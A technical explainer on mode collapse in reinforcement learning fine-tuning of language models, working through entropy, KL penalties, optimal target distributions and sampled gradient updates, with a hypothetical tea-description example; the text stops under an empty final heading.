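# Mode collapse and the loss of rare tokens in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

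## Language models as distributions over text, and how reinforcement learning changes them

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. Most then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely.

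Reinforcement learning often has a side effect called mode collapse, in which the trained model can put nearly all its probability on a few kinds of output. Rare words drop out, answers start to resemble each other, and their typical length shifts. Researchers ran into this well before chat assistants became popular. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists reports from 2017 onwards in video captioning, summarisation, translation, dialogue and code generation.

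### From tokens to whole texts

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. A sampler draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

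The probability of a whole output $y$ given a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the three-token output has probability 0.04. Because the probabilities multiply, small changes compound, so raising the probability of every token in a 100-token answer by 2% makes the answer about seven times as likely.

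The person running the model can also reshape the distribution without any training, through a setting called temperature. With logits $z_v$ and temperature $T$, the sampler uses

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Sampling at temperature $T = 1$ uses the model's own distribution. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, lowering the temperature to $T = 0.5$ changes them to roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of picking the top token approaches 1. Comparisons of a model before and after training must therefore use the same temperature, because a lower temperature after training would reduce variety even if training had not.

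### Why most words are rare

Human writing uses a few words constantly and most words hardly ever. Grammar needs "the" and "of" in almost any sentence, whereas "bergamot" comes up only when somebody is writing about tea or perfume. Zipf's law, which takes its name from the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, describes the pattern. If $r$ is a word's place in the list sorted by frequency, its frequency is approximately

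$$f(r) \approx \frac{C}{r^{s}}, \qquad s \approx 1$$

where $C$ is a constant. Linguists still argue about why the curve has this particular shape, and real text follows it only roughly, but the arithmetic is instructive. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 words and set $s$ to exactly 1. The 100 most common words then make up about 46% of running text and the 1,000 most common about 66%. The other 49,000 words share the remaining third, although none of them turns up more than about once in 11,000 words. They are the tail.

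A model that imitates human writing well reproduces much of this tail. A reader would hardly notice the loss of any single word from it, but losing the whole tail would change a third of the text.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For example, a prompt might have only three possible outputs, A, B and C, with a target distribution $p$ and a distribution $q$ that a policy has learned.

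| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $p$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Policy $q$ | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of outputs, which many people find easier to interpret. The target has 2.8 effective outputs and the policy has 1.4.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two distributions are, and its value depends on which of the two does the averaging. Forward KL averages over samples from the target:

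$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.09} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.01} \approx 0.67$$

Reverse KL averages over samples from the policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.09\ln\tfrac{0.09}{0.3} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.2} \approx 0.39$$

The gap widens when the policy neglects C further. Cut C from 0.01 to 0.0001 and give the difference to A. Forward KL more than doubles, to 1.58, while reverse KL creeps up to 0.44. Reverse KL weights each output by how often the policy produces it, so an output that the policy has almost stopped producing contributes almost nothing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, uses the usual names for the two tendencies: forward KL is mode covering, because it pushes the policy to spread over everything the target contains, and reverse KL is mode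 seeking, because it lets the policy settle on one peak and ignore the others. (A mode is a peak of a distribution.)

The entropy of a policy can mean the entropy over complete outputs or the average entropy of the next-token distributions used to generate them. Training software usually logs the average, as Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. The ambiguity causes trouble in practice because the two quantities need not rise and fall together.

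### What reinforcement learning does to the distribution

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and generates one or more outputs, and a scorer assigns each output a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable. The next round samples from the adjusted policy.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a maths question and two are correct. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from an answer's reward gives its advantage, which is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its magnitude scales the update's size.

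REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest algorithm of this kind. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. The gradient inside the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The bracket in front of it, the advantage, decides whether to move that way or the opposite way, and how far. The formula needs only the value of the reward and never its derivative, so a human rating or the verdict of a program will do. It also gives every token in an output the same advantage: the filler words in a good answer get the same push as the step that made it good.

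Two further terms name the source of the reward:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback) takes its reward from a second network, the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs.
- **RLVR** (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) uses a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number or running tests on code. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), it has become the dominant way to train reasoning models.

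And two name the most common algorithms:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) refines REINFORCE. It stops pushing a token once its probability has moved more than a set fraction from where it stood when the policy wrote the batch, and it trains an extra network to predict the reward, which serves as the baseline.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) keeps PPO's limit but drops the extra network. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

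Left to itself, reward maximisation favours whatever scores highest and has no reason to keep anything else. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. Because the KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own samples, the penalty rises only slightly when the policy drops an output that was already rare. Lambert reports that many teams removed the penalty when they moved to RLVR, because training runs had grown longer and the reward had become harder to exploit. His examples include Magistral and Skywork OR-1, two reasoning models from 2025.

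### Recognising mode collapse

In a hypothetical example, a tea merchant fine-tunes a model to write product descriptions, using a reward model that gives high scores to warm, enthusiastic copy. Before training, "smoky", "malty", "tannic" and "bergamot" each appear a few times in a thousand descriptions. Afterwards, "bergamot" is missing even from the descriptions of Earl Grey, and "delightful" appears throughout the descriptions. The tail of rare tokens has become shorter. The text has also become repetitive, both within a description ("a truly, truly delightful cup") and across descriptions, most of which now open with the same sentence. The average description has grown from 40 tokens to 90.

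Reinforcement learning can make outputs longer or shorter, and a change in length alone is weak evidence. Lambert notes that answers from early RLHF systems grew longer for marginal gains in preference ratings. In reasoning models, however, longer outputs tend to go with better performance.

The merchant might not notice any of this by reading descriptions one at a time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning generally, collapsed outputs are good on whatever the scorer measures, so the fault appears only when somebody looks at many outputs together. Some faults are visible in a single sample, though, including reduced fluency, which Korbak and colleagues also count as a symptom, and degenerate text, which loops or makes no sense while still earning reward.

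The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to generative adversarial networks, which pair a generator with a second network trained to detect generated images. Some of these generators learned to produce only a few of the kinds of image in their training data. Similarly, a language model's policy can concentrate its probability on far fewer outputs than the task allows, even when the other outputs would have earned as much reward. The model's probabilities almost never reach exactly zero, but if a word's probability falls from one in ten thousand to one in a billion, the model for practical purposes no longer produces it.

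*Model collapse* is a different problem from mode collapse, despite the similar name. It happens when developers train a model on text that an earlier model generated, then train another on that model's text, and so on. Each generation's training text contains fewer rare items than the last, even when no reward is involved. Mode collapse can happen within one training run of a single model. Each problem can worsen the other, since a mode-collapsed model is a poor source of training text.

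Telling mode collapse from ordinary specialisation is harder. A model that has learned mathematics should give fewer wrong answers, and that alone makes its outputs less varied. Yu and colleagues separate the two by splitting the entropy over complete outputs according to whether the output succeeded:

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_{+}\,H(Y \mid \text{success}) + p_{-}\,H(Y \mid \text{failure})$$

$H(R)$ is the uncertainty about whether the model succeeds, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of success and failure. For example, a question might have three correct answers and nine wrong ones. The untrained model succeeds half the time and spreads its probability evenly within each group, which gives an entropy of 2.34. One trained model always succeeds and still uses all three correct answers equally, for an entropy of 1.10. Another still fails half the time, uses only one correct answer and splits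 its failures evenly between two wrong ones, for an entropy of 1.04. Total entropy is therefore almost the same for a model that has learned the task and one that has collapsed.

Their experiments suggest that this matters outside toy examples. They trained two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six RLVR algorithms. Failed outputs had higher average token entropy than successful ones at all 12 endpoints they report, and the difference remained clear at 10 of the 12 when they compared the two groups on the same questions. Much of the entropy that training removes may therefore be unwanted. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of a standard set of maths problems. But every trained model they could assess had lost some of its range of correct solution methods. They ran each configuration only once, so the ranking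 of the algorithms is uncertain, though the loss of range across all of them is harder to attribute to chance.

Their definition counts only the loss of distinct, valid solution methods as collapse, so a model that words the same proof more uniformly has only standardised its expression. This seems right for mathematics but fits the tea merchant badly, because the wording is much of what the customer reads, and standardising it removes rare words first.

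Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why variety matters even when a task needs only one good output, such as a translation, though they concede that there is a case for the opposite view. First, users can judge how uncertain the model is from a full distribution, but not from a collapsed one. Second, the single most probable output is often poor. Methods that draw many outputs and compare them, such as taking a majority vote over several chains of reasoning, do substantially better, and they require a model whose samples differ.

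## Working out from the reward what the trained model should output

Each of the usual training objectives has an exact formula for the distribution that maximises it. Anyone who knows the reward and the reference model can use this formula to work out, before training, which outputs the trained model should still produce. If the formula puts nearly all the probability on a few outputs, a better optimiser will only make the model concentrate on them sooner.

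### Maximising reward with no penalty

Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average reward of the policy's outputs:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

The prompt $x$ is fixed throughout, so the formulas omit it. $J$ is an average of rewards, so it cannot exceed the largest reward, $r_{\max}$. Suppose the policy gives probability $\varepsilon > 0$ to an output $y$ that scores less than $r_{\max}$. Moving that probability to a top-scoring output raises $J$ by $\varepsilon\,(r_{\max} - r(y))$, which is positive even if the gap is small. An optimal policy therefore gives zero probability to every output that scores below $r_{\max}$. If three outputs score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20, the optimal policy always produces the first and never the second or third.

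When several outputs tie for the top score, any split of probability among them maximizes expected reward. This is normal in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. A policy that spreads probability over fifty correct proofs has the same expected reward as one that always repeats a single proof, so which policy results depends on the training process. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, gradient updates tend to concentrate probability on one of the tied outputs.

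*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post based on the paper by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, shows samples from a 2021 experiment in which the reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences tie for the highest reward, and repeating the word does not increase it. The model still converged on a narrow range of texts that mention Paris as often as possible.

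Korbak and colleagues argue that poor exploration and a flawed reward make collapse worse but are not its root cause. Sampling texts uniformly from all possible texts, instead of from the policy, would amount to perfect exploration, but the optimum would still be the single best text. Even if the reward captured human preferences exactly and the top-scoring text really were the best one, people would not want a model that generates only that text.

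The point about exploration follows from the algebra, but the point about a perfect reward is a judgement about what models are for. The paper concedes that a task such as translation may call for only one best output. Commenters on the blog post objected more strongly. One wrote that in practice training often should converge to zero entropy, because the model ought to pick the output that looks best, and that anyone who wants ten different samples should reward diversity directly. The post's author replied that the disagreement was about whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

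Rewarding variety among outputs directly is difficult because an ordinary reward scores one output at a time. No score for a single description can specify that 5% of all descriptions should mention bergamot. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) make this point in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, using the example of a model that should mention women in half of its texts.

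### Adding the KL penalty

With the usual penalty, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Now define a target distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

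Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \pi^*(y) - \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \beta \ln Z$. Substitute this into the objective and the reference terms cancel:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Because $Z$ does not depend on the policy, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues prove the result this way, and add that if a network cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly, its optimum is the closest distribution it can represent, as measured by reverse KL.

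Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of new evidence. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds a text inoffensive, and that this probability is 90% for one text and 30% for another. If the two texts are equally likely under the reference model, then at $\beta = 1$, $\pi^*$ gives them 75% and 25% of their combined probability. The reference model would produce them in the same proportions if one reader screened its output and discarded any text they found offensive.

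At $\beta = 0.1$ the likelihoods become $0.9^{10}$ and $0.3^{10}$, as if ten independent readers all had to approve, and the odds rise from 3:1 to 59,049:1. A small $\beta$ thus treats one score as many agreeing pieces of evidence, which is a strong assumption when the reward model can be wrong. The Bayesian view does not determine how many pieces to count, and the paper notes that it offers limited guidance on choosing settings.

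The paper also credits the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further, offering a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every output with a nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability in $\pi^*$. The proof is sound, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero, and mode collapse can occur without them.

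### Comparing two outputs

Dividing the target probability of one output by that of another removes $Z$ and leaves a formula that needs no knowledge of any other output:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its analysis on this equation. The table gives the odds in the target of a common tea description against a rare one, when the reference model writes the common one 60 times as often.

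| β | Equal rewards | Common one scores 0.1 more | Rare one scores 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60:1 | 163:1 | 22:1 |
| 0.05 | 60:1 | 443:1 | 8:1 |
| 0.01 | 60:1 | 1,300,000:1 | 1:367 |

With equal rewards, the odds stay at 60:1 whatever the value of $\beta$. Changing the penalty, even lowering it to encourage exploration, therefore doesn't help an equally good but less likely output. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7 at $\beta = 0.05$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, the factor exceeds $10^{43}$.

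When the rare description scores higher, $\beta$ determines which of the two is more likely. They are equally likely when $\beta$ equals the reward gap divided by the difference in log reference probability, which here is $0.1/\ln 60 \approx 0.024$. The odds stay within 3:1 in either direction only for $\beta$ between about 0.019 and 0.033. Balancing a third good description with these two would usually require a different value, so no single $\beta$ can be expected to balance them all.

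GX-Chen and colleagues tested the balance point in a simulation with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two high-reward regions. The reference model gave more probability to the region with a reward of 0.75 than to the one with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicted that the higher-reward region would become the more likely one after training once $\beta$ fell below about 0.132, and the switch occurred between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

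Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters in these calculations, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ copied from another project means little unless the rewards have the same scale. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of each group, which changes the ratio separately for every prompt.

### Whether the direction of the KL penalty matters

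A common explanation of mode collapse is that reverse KL divergence is mode-seeking. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, for example, argues that RLVR methods are prone to collapse because they minimise reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. They point out that the contrast between mode-seeking and mode-covering behaviour comes from cases where the model is too simple to match its target. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two humps must either sit on one hump or stretch across both. A flexible model can reproduce both humps, and both directions of KL divergence reach their minimum of zero when the model matches the target exactly. Large language models are flexible in this sense, so the question is whether the target has several humps.

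GX-Chen and colleagues call a target distribution "multimodal" if all high-reward outputs have high probability. The odds formula shows two common ways a target can fail to be multimodal. If rewards differ slightly and $\beta$ is small, the highest-reward output dominates. If rewards are equal but the reference model gives one answer much higher probability than the others, the target keeps the same odds.

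Some teams use a forward KL penalty instead, $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, in the hope of covering more modes. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum as well. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must bring no gain, so $r(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ must equal the same constant $\Lambda$ for every output. Rearranging gives

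$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is slightly larger than the highest reward and takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. (The derivation assumes that the reference model can produce a top-scoring output.) Two outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so here too they keep their reference odds. When rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, $\Lambda$ approaches the top reward and the best output takes most of the probability.

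The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that forward and reverse penalties both tend to specify targets concentrated on a single high-reward region. As a statement about the biggest peak this is right, but the two penalties treat the runner-up very differently. For two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1, the formulas give these odds:

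| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7:1 | 4:1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000:1 | 20:1 |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³:1 | 200:1 |

As $\beta$ falls, the probability of the lower-scoring output shrinks exponentially under the reverse penalty but only about in proportion to $\beta$ under the forward one. A 200:1 ratio is a failure for somebody who wants balanced modes, but if the aim is for rare words to turn up occasionally, it is far better than never producing them. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the forward-penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so it is less certain that training achieves this ratio.

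Their experiment with a real language model only partly supports the theory. They prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already produced more often. The formula predicts that 1 stays more likely than 2, but it also predicts that the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the original model, and it cannot explain a run that settles on 2. Training must therefore have removed variety that the optimum would have kept. Their remedy rescales the rewards of good outputs so that the target distribution gives them equal probability.

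### Groups of outputs that rise and fall together

Real models generalise, so an update that favours one solution also favours similar ones, even though a flexible model could in principle adjust each output separately. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, treat a group of similar solutions as a unit and call it a strategy. They prove that, under their assumptions, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the reward gap between it and the next best is large enough relative to $\beta$. The result holds for the KL penalty and for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

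Even in RLVR, where all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy can strongly favour one strategy over another because strategies succeed at different rates. Suppose two strategies for a maths problem are equally common under the reference model, but one gives the right answer 90% of the time and the other 60%. If the policy could adjust the probability of every output separately, its optimum for small $\beta$ would drop nearly all the failures, leaving odds of about 1.5:1 in favour of the first strategy. If it can only raise or lower the probability of a whole strategy, the optimum depends on the average rewards, 0.9 and 0.6. At $\beta = 0.05$ the odds are then $e^{0.3/0.05}$, or about 400:1.

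A real model lies somewhere between these extremes. Huang and colleagues found some evidence for the grouping. On a standard set of maths problems, updates on one solution reinforced others using the same method much more than solutions using a different one. Their theorem still assumes a fixed reward for each strategy, an assumption that holds at best for a limited part of training. It is safest to treat the calculation for separate outputs as an optimistic estimate of how much variety the objective preserves.

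### Rewarding an output for being probable

An engineer who worries that reinforcement learning will produce clumsy text might reward each output with its own log-probability under the reference model, $r(y) = \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. This looks like a way of staying close to the original model, but it has the opposite effect on variety. With no KL penalty, the optimum is the single text that the reference model considers most probable. With a penalty, substituting the reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

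$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability before rescaling, so odds of 60:1 become 3,600:1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 11 and the same odds become more than $10^{19}$:1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely output approaches 1.

The ordinary KL penalty also contains the reference log-probability, and yet on its own it does not cause collapse. The reason is an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states as a lemma:

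$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The sum is larger when the policy concentrates on probable texts, while the entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. With equal weights, their total is highest when the policy matches the reference model. A reward for log-probability adds weight only to the sum, so the optimal policy shifts towards probable texts.

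An entropy bonus shifts the balance the other way. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding $\eta H(\pi)$ to the penalised objective changes the optimum to

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

With $\eta = \beta$, the probability ratio between two equally rewarded outputs falls from 60:1 to $\sqrt{60}$:1, or about 8:1, which changing $\beta$ alone could not achieve. But the bonus flattens the whole reference distribution, including the well-founded gap in probability between sensible text and nonsense. Reward gaps also still have an exponential effect on probability ratios, with the exponent now scaled by $1/(\beta+\eta)$.

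Some researchers deliberately reward a model for responses it already gives high probability. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term sharpening for training that tilts a model towards the responses it is most confident in, which can help when those responses also tend to be better. Such training is attractive because nobody has to supply correct answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines a range of rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its samples. Its analysis finds that all of these methods converge towards a sharper version of the model's initial distribution. In its experiments, performance first rose and then fell, and when it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness.

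Rewarding total log-probability also favours short outputs, because each additional token multiplies an output's probability by a number no greater than one. An output of ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores higher than one of forty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, although the longer text is more predictable at every step. When *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tested this reward on Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy and average length both fell sharply. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the reward divided by length wrote overly long answers and also got worse.

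### From outputs to rare tokens

All the formulas so far concern complete outputs. To find out what happens to a token $v$, add up the target probabilities of all the outputs that contain it. Writing $P(v)$ for the probability that an output contains $v$ at least once,

$$\frac{P^*(v)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y \text{ contains } v\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]}$$

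A token becomes rarer if the outputs containing it have a lower average $e^{r/\beta}$ than outputs in general. The reward doesn't have to penalise the token itself. If "tannic" occurs mostly in dry, factual copy, a reward for warmth is enough to make it rarer.

Suppose the tea merchant's reference model uses "bergamot" in 5 of every 1,000 descriptions, and those descriptions score 0.1 less than all the others. In the target at $\beta = 0.05$, the word appears in about 0.7 of every 1,000 descriptions. At $\beta = 0.01$, it appears in one in 4.4 million. Now suppose that one in five of the "bergamot" descriptions scores as high as the descriptions without the word. At $\beta = 0.01$, the word then appears in about one description in 1,000, and nearly all of these are the higher-scoring kind. A rare token therefore survives only if some outputs that contain it score well, and the fewer contexts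 it has, the more its survival depends on the scores of a few texts.

To estimate the target distribution without training, one can draw a few thousand outputs from the reference model, score them, and weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$. The share of the total weight on outputs containing a token estimates how often outputs from the target would contain it. When $\beta$ is small, a few samples may carry almost all the weight, which makes the estimates noisy but is also a sign that the target is narrow. The test also misses any output too rare to appear in the sample, even one that the target strongly favours. If a token keeps its weight across many sampled outputs but the trained policy has lost it, the cause is probably the training process rather than the reward.

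## How sampled updates take probability away from rare tokens

Training can remove outputs that the optimal policy would keep, as it did when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for answering 1 or 2. Much of this loss comes from how training computes its updates. Updates change the probabilities of common tokens faster than those of equally good rare ones, and the samples used to compute them seldom include rare tokens.

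### The gradient at one position

Take a single position in a text, where the policy must choose the next token. Let $r_v$ be the average reward of the outputs that continue with token $v$, so that the expected reward is $J = \sum_u p_u r_u$. Raising one logit changes every probability, because the probabilities must still add up to one:

$$\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial z_v} = p_u\,(\mathbf{1}[u=v] - p_v)$$

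The symbol $\mathbf{1}[u=v]$ equals 1 when $u$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $r_u$ and adding up over all tokens gives the gradient for each logit:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_v} = p_v r_v - p_v \sum_u p_u r_u = p_v\,(r_v - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward at this position, so the bracket is the token's advantage. Because the advantage is multiplied by $p_v$, two tokens with the same advantage get updates proportional to their current probabilities, and a rare token gets a smaller boost than a common one when that advantage is positive.

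Suppose a common token and a rare token are equally correct, and a third token is wrong. The average reward is 0.55. Gradient ascent with a step size of 1 adds each gradient to the corresponding logit.

| Token | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Gradient | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.609 |
| Rare, correct | 0.05 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.0497 |
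| Wrong | 0.45 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.2475 | 0.342 |

The step multiplies the ratio of the two correct tokens' probabilities by $e^{0.225 - 0.0225} \approx 1.22$, raising it from 10:1 to about 12:1. The rare token loses a little probability, although its reward was well above average. With much smaller steps, its probability would rise slightly at first, to about 0.0502, and then start to fall.

The ratio keeps growing as the model improves. With very small training steps, it reaches about 25:1 when the wrong token's probability has fallen to 10%, and about 82:1 when that probability has fallen to 1%. By then, accuracy at this position has risen from 55% to 99%, while the rare correct token's probability has dropped from 5% to 1.2%. After that, the updates become very small because nearly every sample is correct and the advantages are close to zero.

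*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves the general version for any two outcomes $i$ and $j$ with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$, in the limit of very small steps:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The paper describes a feedback loop in which a slightly more probable outcome gets larger updates, which make it more probable and its next updates larger still. The paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, cancels the probability factor. The paper also concludes that collapse is unavoidable even when all rewards are equal, but the equation does not support this, because equal rewards make every advantage zero and so produce no change. The ratio between two good outcomes widens only while worse outcomes are losing probability, or because of random sampling noise, which the equation leaves out.

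The analysis above assumes that training can adjust each logit independently. In a real network, updates generalise, so a token can also gain or lose probability from texts in which it never appears.

### Tokens that no sample contains

In practice training estimates the gradient from samples. Suppose the policy draws token $a$ and the output earns advantage $A$. With step size $\eta$, the logits at that position change by

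$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[v=a] - p_v)$$

which is the form that Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive for GRPO. Averaged over all possible draws, this equals the gradient above. A single batch can be a long way from the average, though. A token with a probability of 0.001 appears at least once in 64 samples with a probability of $1 - 0.999^{64}$, or about 6%. In the other 94% of batches it gets no credit, however good the outputs containing it would have been. Many teams draw fewer samples than that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, use eight responses per prompt, which brings the chance down to 0.8%.

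*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that raising the logit of a token with probability $p_k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the probability of every other token by the same fraction, about $\varepsilon p_k$. A rare token therefore loses no larger a share than a common one. But a common token is soon sampled again and has a chance to regain the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.001 is sampled only once in 1,000 draws on average.

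When a rare token is finally drawn, its update depends on the rest of the output, because every token in an output shares one advantage. Suppose the tea merchant's model writes "bergamot" in a description that the reward model marks down for its dull last sentence. "Bergamot" is penalized along with the rest. With a step size of 1 and an advantage of −1, its probability falls from 0.001 to about 0.00037, and the average wait for the next draw grows from 1,000 samples to about 2,700. If the description had scored well, with an advantage of +1, the wait would have shrunk to about 370. Real step sizes are far smaller, but the effect has the same direction. A rare token that happens to appear in low-scoring outputs early in training is then drawn less often, which gives it fewer chances to recover.

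### Why a constant reward can sharpen the distribution

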